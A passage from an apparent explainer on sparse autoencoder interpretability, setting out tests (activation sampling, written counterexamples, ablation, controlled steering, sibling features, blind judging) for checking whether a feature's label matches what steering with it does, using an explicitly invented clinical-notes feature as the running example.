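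In Anthropic's experiments, damage from steering is unlikely to explain the whole effect of the anti-abortion feature on answers about immigration, because Claude 3 Sonnet also connected the two subjects without steering. But there is no similar evidence from unsteered text for the rise in age bias from the "gender bias awareness" feature, and steering in a random direction might also have raised the bias score.

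Ablating the race feature roughly halved the share of Black patients among the cocaine users that the smaller Gemma model invented. Ablation can't push a feature beyond its natural range, so strong steering didn't create the link between race and drug use. The increases in predicted belligerence are less secure, because Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strengths partly for producing that prediction. Weaker steering might have produced a much smaller increase.

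## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Suppose a researcher wants to find out why steering with the clinical-notes feature makes a model write about prisoners. Each explanation predicts something different about texts and interventions that she hasn't tried yet. She therefore starts by writing down one candidate for each:

- The feature responds to records that staff write at the end of a shift (a wrong label).
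- It stands for both medicine and imprisonment (several meanings).
- It stands for dependence on other people's care, which covers infants at home but not soldiers in barracks (a wider concept).
- It stands for clinical notes, and the prisoners appear because she steered too hard (an intervention artefact).

All the results given for this feature below are invented.

She can't settle the matter by studying only when the feature fires. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such data generally leave both the size and the sign of an intervention's effect open. Suppose every text in a corpus has a value of 4 on the care axis, as the clinical note and the prison report did in the two-dimensional example. Later layers ignore the care axis in one model, but in a second model they add 3 logits to "inmate" for each unit of care above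 4. Both models give the same output on every text, and the feature fires identically in both. But steering at strength 10 adds 8 units of care, which raises "inmate" by 24 logits in the second model and doesn't change it in the first.

The proof applies when steering moves the model's activity in a direction in which the observed texts don't vary. This condition was easy to meet in Guo and colleagues' evaluation, because they compared at most 11 prompts at a time, and 11 prompts can't vary in more than ten directions. A large corpus varies in many more directions, so the condition is harder to meet.

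### Reading past the top examples

The researcher first looks at passages from the feature's whole range of activations. In the method that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes, one language model writes a description of the feature from up to ten top-activating examples plus five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. Another model then tests the description on separate articles, using up to 50 passages where the feature fires and 50 random ones where it doesn't. A harder test uses passages where the feature doesn't fire but one with a similar decoder direction does.

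Random text rarely shows that a label is wrong, as with the neuron for "2000" described earlier. A better test of the label "clinical notes" is a prison report that activates a similar feature.

Quarters that hold equal numbers of activations can mix strong and weak ones, however. The imagined bridge feature from earlier fired strongly on 100 tokens about the bridge and weakly on 900 others, so its strongest quarter contains 250 tokens, only 100 of which are about the bridge. The researcher therefore also divides the range of activation strengths into five equal bands and reads 20 passages from each. She does this once with general web text and once with court records and novels, where a feature for "clinical notes" should rarely fire.

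### Writing texts that could break the label

A corpus may not contain the cases that distinguish her candidates, so she writes some. She feeds the unsteered model 20 short texts of each kind: a prisoner waiting for dinner, a foster child's first week, an infant at home, a day in a barracks and a warehouse log. For each setting with people in care, she adds a text with the same vocabulary but nobody in care, such as a prison's annual budget. She records both the activation and the encoder's value before the threshold, because a feature can come close to firing without firing.

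Another test is to try to fool the feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried this on features that other researchers would have labeled "reasoning". For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated worked-out reasoning from ordinary text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature, such as "wait" or "let", into ordinary text.

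Across 22 combinations, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, counting increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 combinations in the main results, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large increase, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Many of these features therefore seem to respond to words that often accompany reasoning.

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 features that the inserted words had hardly affected. A language model guessed what each feature detects and tried to prove the "reasoning" label wrong. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but raised the feature's activation above half its maximum, and paraphrases of real reasoning that kept the activation below 5% of its maximum. None of the 248 features passed. But the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a search that long might also reject many good labels. Running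 the same test on features whose labels nobody doubts would show how often that happens.

For the clinical-notes feature, the researcher adds "mg" and "obs stable" to a soup recipe, and rewrites a ward note as a letter to a friend, keeping the medical facts the same. If the feature fires on the recipe but not on the letter, it detects the style of a chart, and the label "clinical notes" is wrong even as a description of what the feature fires on.

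### Ablating the feature where it fires

Next she tests whether the model uses the feature to write about care on ordinary text. She sets the feature to zero on ward notes and compares the effect on medical words, such as "bilateral", with the effect on words about care, such as "fed" or "visited".

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends several controls for edits like this. A null edit runs the whole procedure without changing the feature, so any difference in the output points to a fault in the set-up. The researcher can also replace the feature's value with one from another ward note, which is less likely to put the model in an unusual state than setting the value to zero.

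An ablation that changes nothing doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the feature, because another part of the model may carry the same information. A successful edit can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024), where an edit moved activity in a direction with two components: one that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and one that could change the output but was normally inactive. The edit changed the model's answer by a route that the model hadn't been using. If steering with the clinical-notes feature makes care words more likely but ablating it on ward notes doesn't change their probability, either a route like this or a backup elsewhere in the model may explain the result.

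Ablating a feature in thousands of texts takes a lot of computation, but a gradient gives a cheap estimate. For feature i, the change in a word's logit is roughly

−fᵢ(x) (dᵢ · g)

where g measures how quickly the logit rises as the activity changes. Guo and colleagues tested estimates of this kind on four pairs of models and SAEs. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from a linear fit between activations and outputs had the right sign in only 17% to 35%. These figures are below half probably because the fit used only the last token, so it predicted no change for a feature that fired only earlier.

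In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a firing-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter the size of the first. They picked the example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

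### Steering beside fair controls

The researcher then steers on five kinds of prompt, from recipes to hospital stories, adding and subtracting the feature's direction at strengths of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the residual stream's length. For each combination, she also steers with 50 random directions of the same length and with 20 other features from the same dictionary.

Steering vectors of equal length don't necessarily have equally strong effects. *Look Before You Steer*, a 2026 paper on the geometry of steering, reports that "crowded" features, which have many close neighbours among the decoder directions, produce a set level of refusal at smaller steering strengths than isolated features do. The control features should therefore be about as crowded as the feature being tested.

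She could also match the directions by how much they damage the model's predictions, instead of by length. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) choose each direction's strength so that the model's average loss on text rises by 0.5. If they measure loss in natural-log units, as is usual, the probability that the steered model gives the correct next token falls to about 61% of its former value, on geometric average. The two comparisons test slightly different things, and an effect that appears in both is hard to dismiss as an artefact.

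### Recording which features steering switches on

People who read steered text tend to notice what they expect. An SAE can give a fuller record of what changed, and Chalnev and colleagues introduced a method for this. They steered Gemma-2-2B with every feature of a 16,384-feature SAE, generated 896 short texts for each, and fed the texts back through the model to see which features fired. The steering effect is then a list with one number per feature:

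y = E[f(x) on steered text] − E[f(x) on unsteered text]

where E is the average over all texts and tokens. This describes the text that the model wrote, not the steering vector's direct effect on later layers.

One feature fires on names of months, but steering with it produces the digits of years. It fires only when the month follows a day, as in "1st of January", where a year is a natural continuation. Another feature fires on "say", and steering with it increases the activation of a feature for "hello". Chalnev and colleagues chose the month example by hand, but it shows how listing a feature's effects can reveal a relation that is not apparent from its label or a quick reading.

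However, the top of the list can mislead. The largest increase under the month feature, 4.58, was in a feature that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning. The next largest, 1.38, was in a feature for the number two. For the clinical-notes feature, the researcher would make the same list for her random directions and look for features that rise only under the feature's own direction. If features for prisons, foster care and infants all rise, that supports "dependence on care" better than a few striking stories would.

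Chalnev and colleagues also trained a simple model on 50,000 decoder directions from a larger SAE to predict these effects, then used it to build steering vectors with a chosen effect. In a test of steering a language model to write about London, the London feature's own decoder direction scored 0.006 at its best strength, on a scale from 0 to 1. The vector they built to activate that feature in the output scored 0.54. So a direction that makes a model write about a topic can differ from the decoder direction of the feature that detects the topic.

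*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* uses a second SAE, at a later layer, to measure side effects while the steered model is still running. For each of 300 features in each of four models, it counts how many features in a fixed panel change by more than 0.05, then divides by the size of the logit change. In GPT-2 small, features with more crowded decoder directions tended to disturb more of the panel, with a correlation of 0.47. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that a simple predictor had marked as clean disturbed 0.21 panel features per unit of logit change, compared with 0.28 for those marked as messy. The predictor still worked with a dictionary four times larger, but using it to choose features helped less reliably.

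The count is less useful for explaining a mismatch because it doesn't show which features changed. The panel contains only frequently active features, so it could easily leave out one for prison meals. If the clinical-notes feature really stands for dependence on care, the method would count a prison feature that switches on as a side effect, even though it is part of that concept.

### Sign and specificity where the answers are known

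In a real model, nobody knows for certain what a feature should do. Bal therefore also tested SAEs on a toy model with 32 known inputs that it compresses into eight dimensions. The model represents 22 of the inputs well. For each of these, Bal took the SAE feature whose decoder direction matched it best and measured how often the feature fired when only that input was present. He then measured the specificity of ablation and steering:

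specificity = change in the intended output / average absolute change in the other outputs

A value near 1 means that the intervention moves its target no more than it moves everything else.

An error in Bal's early code shows why the sign of the cosine matters. The code ignored the sign when matching decoder directions to inputs, so a direction pointing exactly away from an input counted as a perfect match. But when steering, it always turned the feature up. In a check with a direction that pointed the wrong way, the measured effect was zero, although turning the feature down would have produced the intended output.

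Fixing the error revealed features that could steer toward an input they never fired on. The toy model sometimes represents two inputs as opposite directions on one line, and the SAE gives the line a single feature. In one case, this feature fired on every sample of the first input and none of the second, so ablating it had no effect on the second input. But steering with it in reverse raised the second input's output 310 times as much as it changed the average other output. Bal found five such pairs across two SAEs, with steering specificities between 143 and 310.

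The clinical-notes feature could have an opposite of this kind, which the researcher would find only by steering in both directions. Bal's results also show that an ablation effect of zero should be reported with the share of texts on which the feature fired, because ablating a feature that was already off has no effect either.

In Bal's badly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 best matches (77%) never fired for their input. His summary describes this as up to 77% of the features that pass the matching test, but he mentions only one of the 17 as passing. In a later run that controlled randomness more strictly, the matched feature never fired for 3 of the 18 inputs with a passing match in the badly trained SAE, and for 2 of 22 in the well-trained one.

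Interventions also look much more specific in the toy model than in a real one. In the well-trained toy SAE, the median specificity was 134 for ablation and 38 for steering. For the seven concepts with a close enough match in GPT-2 small, the medians were 1.6 and 2.2, and both confidence intervals included values below 1. Seven is a small sample, and Bal had to estimate each concept's direction from a few prompts. Even so, a researcher who reports that steering "worked" on a real feature should also measure how much else changed.

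### Sibling features and a new description

The researcher now searches a larger dictionary for features whose decoder directions are similar to that of the clinical-notes feature. She reads the texts on which they fire to see whether the features each cover part of one concept, as features for ward notes, prisons and foster care would.

Finally, she writes a new description and gives it to a blind judge, who tests it on fresh firing data and fresh steered text. Outputs from sibling features are a better comparison for the steered text than outputs from two random features, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, for the same reason that a prison report is a better negative than a football report. Random features would make the test too easy here, because "dependence on care" and "life in institutions" could both pass it.

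### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Wrong label | Several meanings | Wider concept | Intervention artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range of activations, two corpora | Passages share something else, such as being shift records | A separate theme, prisoners, at lower activations | Other kinds of care at lower activations, unless other features took them over | Clinical notes throughout |
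| New non-medical texts, no steering | Fires on warehouse logs | Fires on prisoners but not infants | Fires on both, unless other features took them over | Silent |
| Ablation where the feature fires | Words typical of shift records fall | Medical words fall in notes, prison words in prison texts | Care words fall in both, or in notes alone if it is silent elsewhere | Care words don't change |
| Steering beside controls | Output resembles shift records | Medicine and prisoners, but not infants | Infants as well as prisoners, even at low strengths | Prisoners only at high strengths, or under random directions too |
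| Larger dictionary | Siblings for other kinds of record | Separate features for medicine and prisoners | Siblings for different kinds of care | No clear prediction |
| Blind judge | "Shift records" passes both tests | Only a description with both meanings passes both | "Dependence on care" passes both, or steering alone if other features took over its cases | "Clinical notes" passes on firing but fails on the original steered text |

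The predictions are tendencies, and more than one explanation can hold at once.

### A pattern that settles the matter

Suppose the researcher gets these results. In the middle band of activations, 15 of 40 passages are ward notes, 9 are about prisons, 8 about foster care, 6 about nursing homes, and 2 have no obvious topic. The feature fires on 17 of her 20 texts about infants at home, but on only 2 of 20 about barracks and on none of the warehouse logs. Ablating it in prison reports lowers the logits of care words by 0.6 on average and those of other words by 0.1. When she steers at 10% of the stream's length on non-medical prompts, 35% of the continuations mention someone in another person's care, compared with 4% without steering and 5% with random directions.

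The warehouse logs count against the explanation that the feature represents shift records. A steering artefact can't explain why the feature activates on prison reports when the model isn't steered, or why ablating it there makes care words less likely. The explanation that the feature has two meanings, medicine and imprisonment, doesn't predict the infant result. Someone could add infants as a third meaning and foster children as a fourth, but only after seeing each result, whereas "dependence on care" predicted the infant result in advance. The barracks texts count against "life in institutions". The label should therefore change to something like "people who depend on others' care", with clinical notes as the strongest case.

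### Silence on non-medical cases

Suppose steering gives the same results, but the feature fires on ward notes and on none of 100 non-medical texts about people in care. The comparison with random directions still makes an artefact unlikely, but at least three explanations of the feature are consistent with its not firing on the non-medical texts.

Two of the explanations are the forms of absorption described earlier, in which either a general care feature no longer fires on its other cases or a clinical feature represents care on ward notes in place of the general feature. The third is a learned association, in which one decoder direction combines clinical notes and care, and there is no general care feature. Finding a prison feature whose decoder direction also includes care doesn't distinguish these explanations, because under all three some feature has to reconstruct the care part of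 a prison report.

Steering with a general care feature should add care to the text without medical terms, while the other two explanations predict both. If medical terms are missing, the researcher can test directly whether absorption makes the feature miss some cases. In the earlier absorption example, the care feature had an encoder of (1, −1), where the second dimension measured imprisonment. Its value on a prison report at (1, 1) is 0. If she removes the imprisonment part of the vector, the report moves to (1, 0) and the feature's value rises to 1. In a real model she would need to estimate the imprisonment direction, for example from the average difference between prison reports and other texts about care. The expected result is a prediction from invented weights, and a poor estimate of the direction could make the test fail.

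If medical terms do appear, she can search for a feature that fires on most texts about people in care but not on ward notes. Finding one would be evidence for absorption. Failing to find one would be only weak evidence for a learned association, because that dictionary might lack the general feature or split it into several parts.

### How to report the feature

A report on such a feature needs to describe firing and steering separately, because a single label would hide how they differ. It should also give the steering strength relative to the length of the residual stream vector. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that an SAE can double a decoder direction's length and halve the feature's activation without changing the reconstruction. A steering strength of 1 would then push the model twice as far. The report also has to name the version of the SAE, because Bal's exact counts changed when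 he retrained his SAEs.

Uncertainty estimates should account for the number of prompts as well as the number of texts, because texts from the same prompt aren't independent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that unsteered Qwen had an 88% disclaimer rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 79–93% when they treated the replies as independent. Resampling the eight prompts widened the interval to 77–97%.

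For the silent version of the clinical-notes feature, the entry might look like this, with all details invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Number 4,210, layer 12, SAE version 2, decoder length 1 |
| Firing | Ward notes and discharge summaries in two corpora; none of 100 non-medical texts about people in care |
| Steering | From 10% of the stream's length, adds people in others' care, including prisoners and infants, and some medical terms |
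| Ablation | In ward notes, lowers both medical words and care words |
| Conditions | Five kinds of prompt, four strengths in each direction, 50 random directions, 20 features from the same dictionary |
| Explanation favoured | Learned association between clinical notes and care, with low confidence; a search for a general care feature found none, but absorption remains possible |
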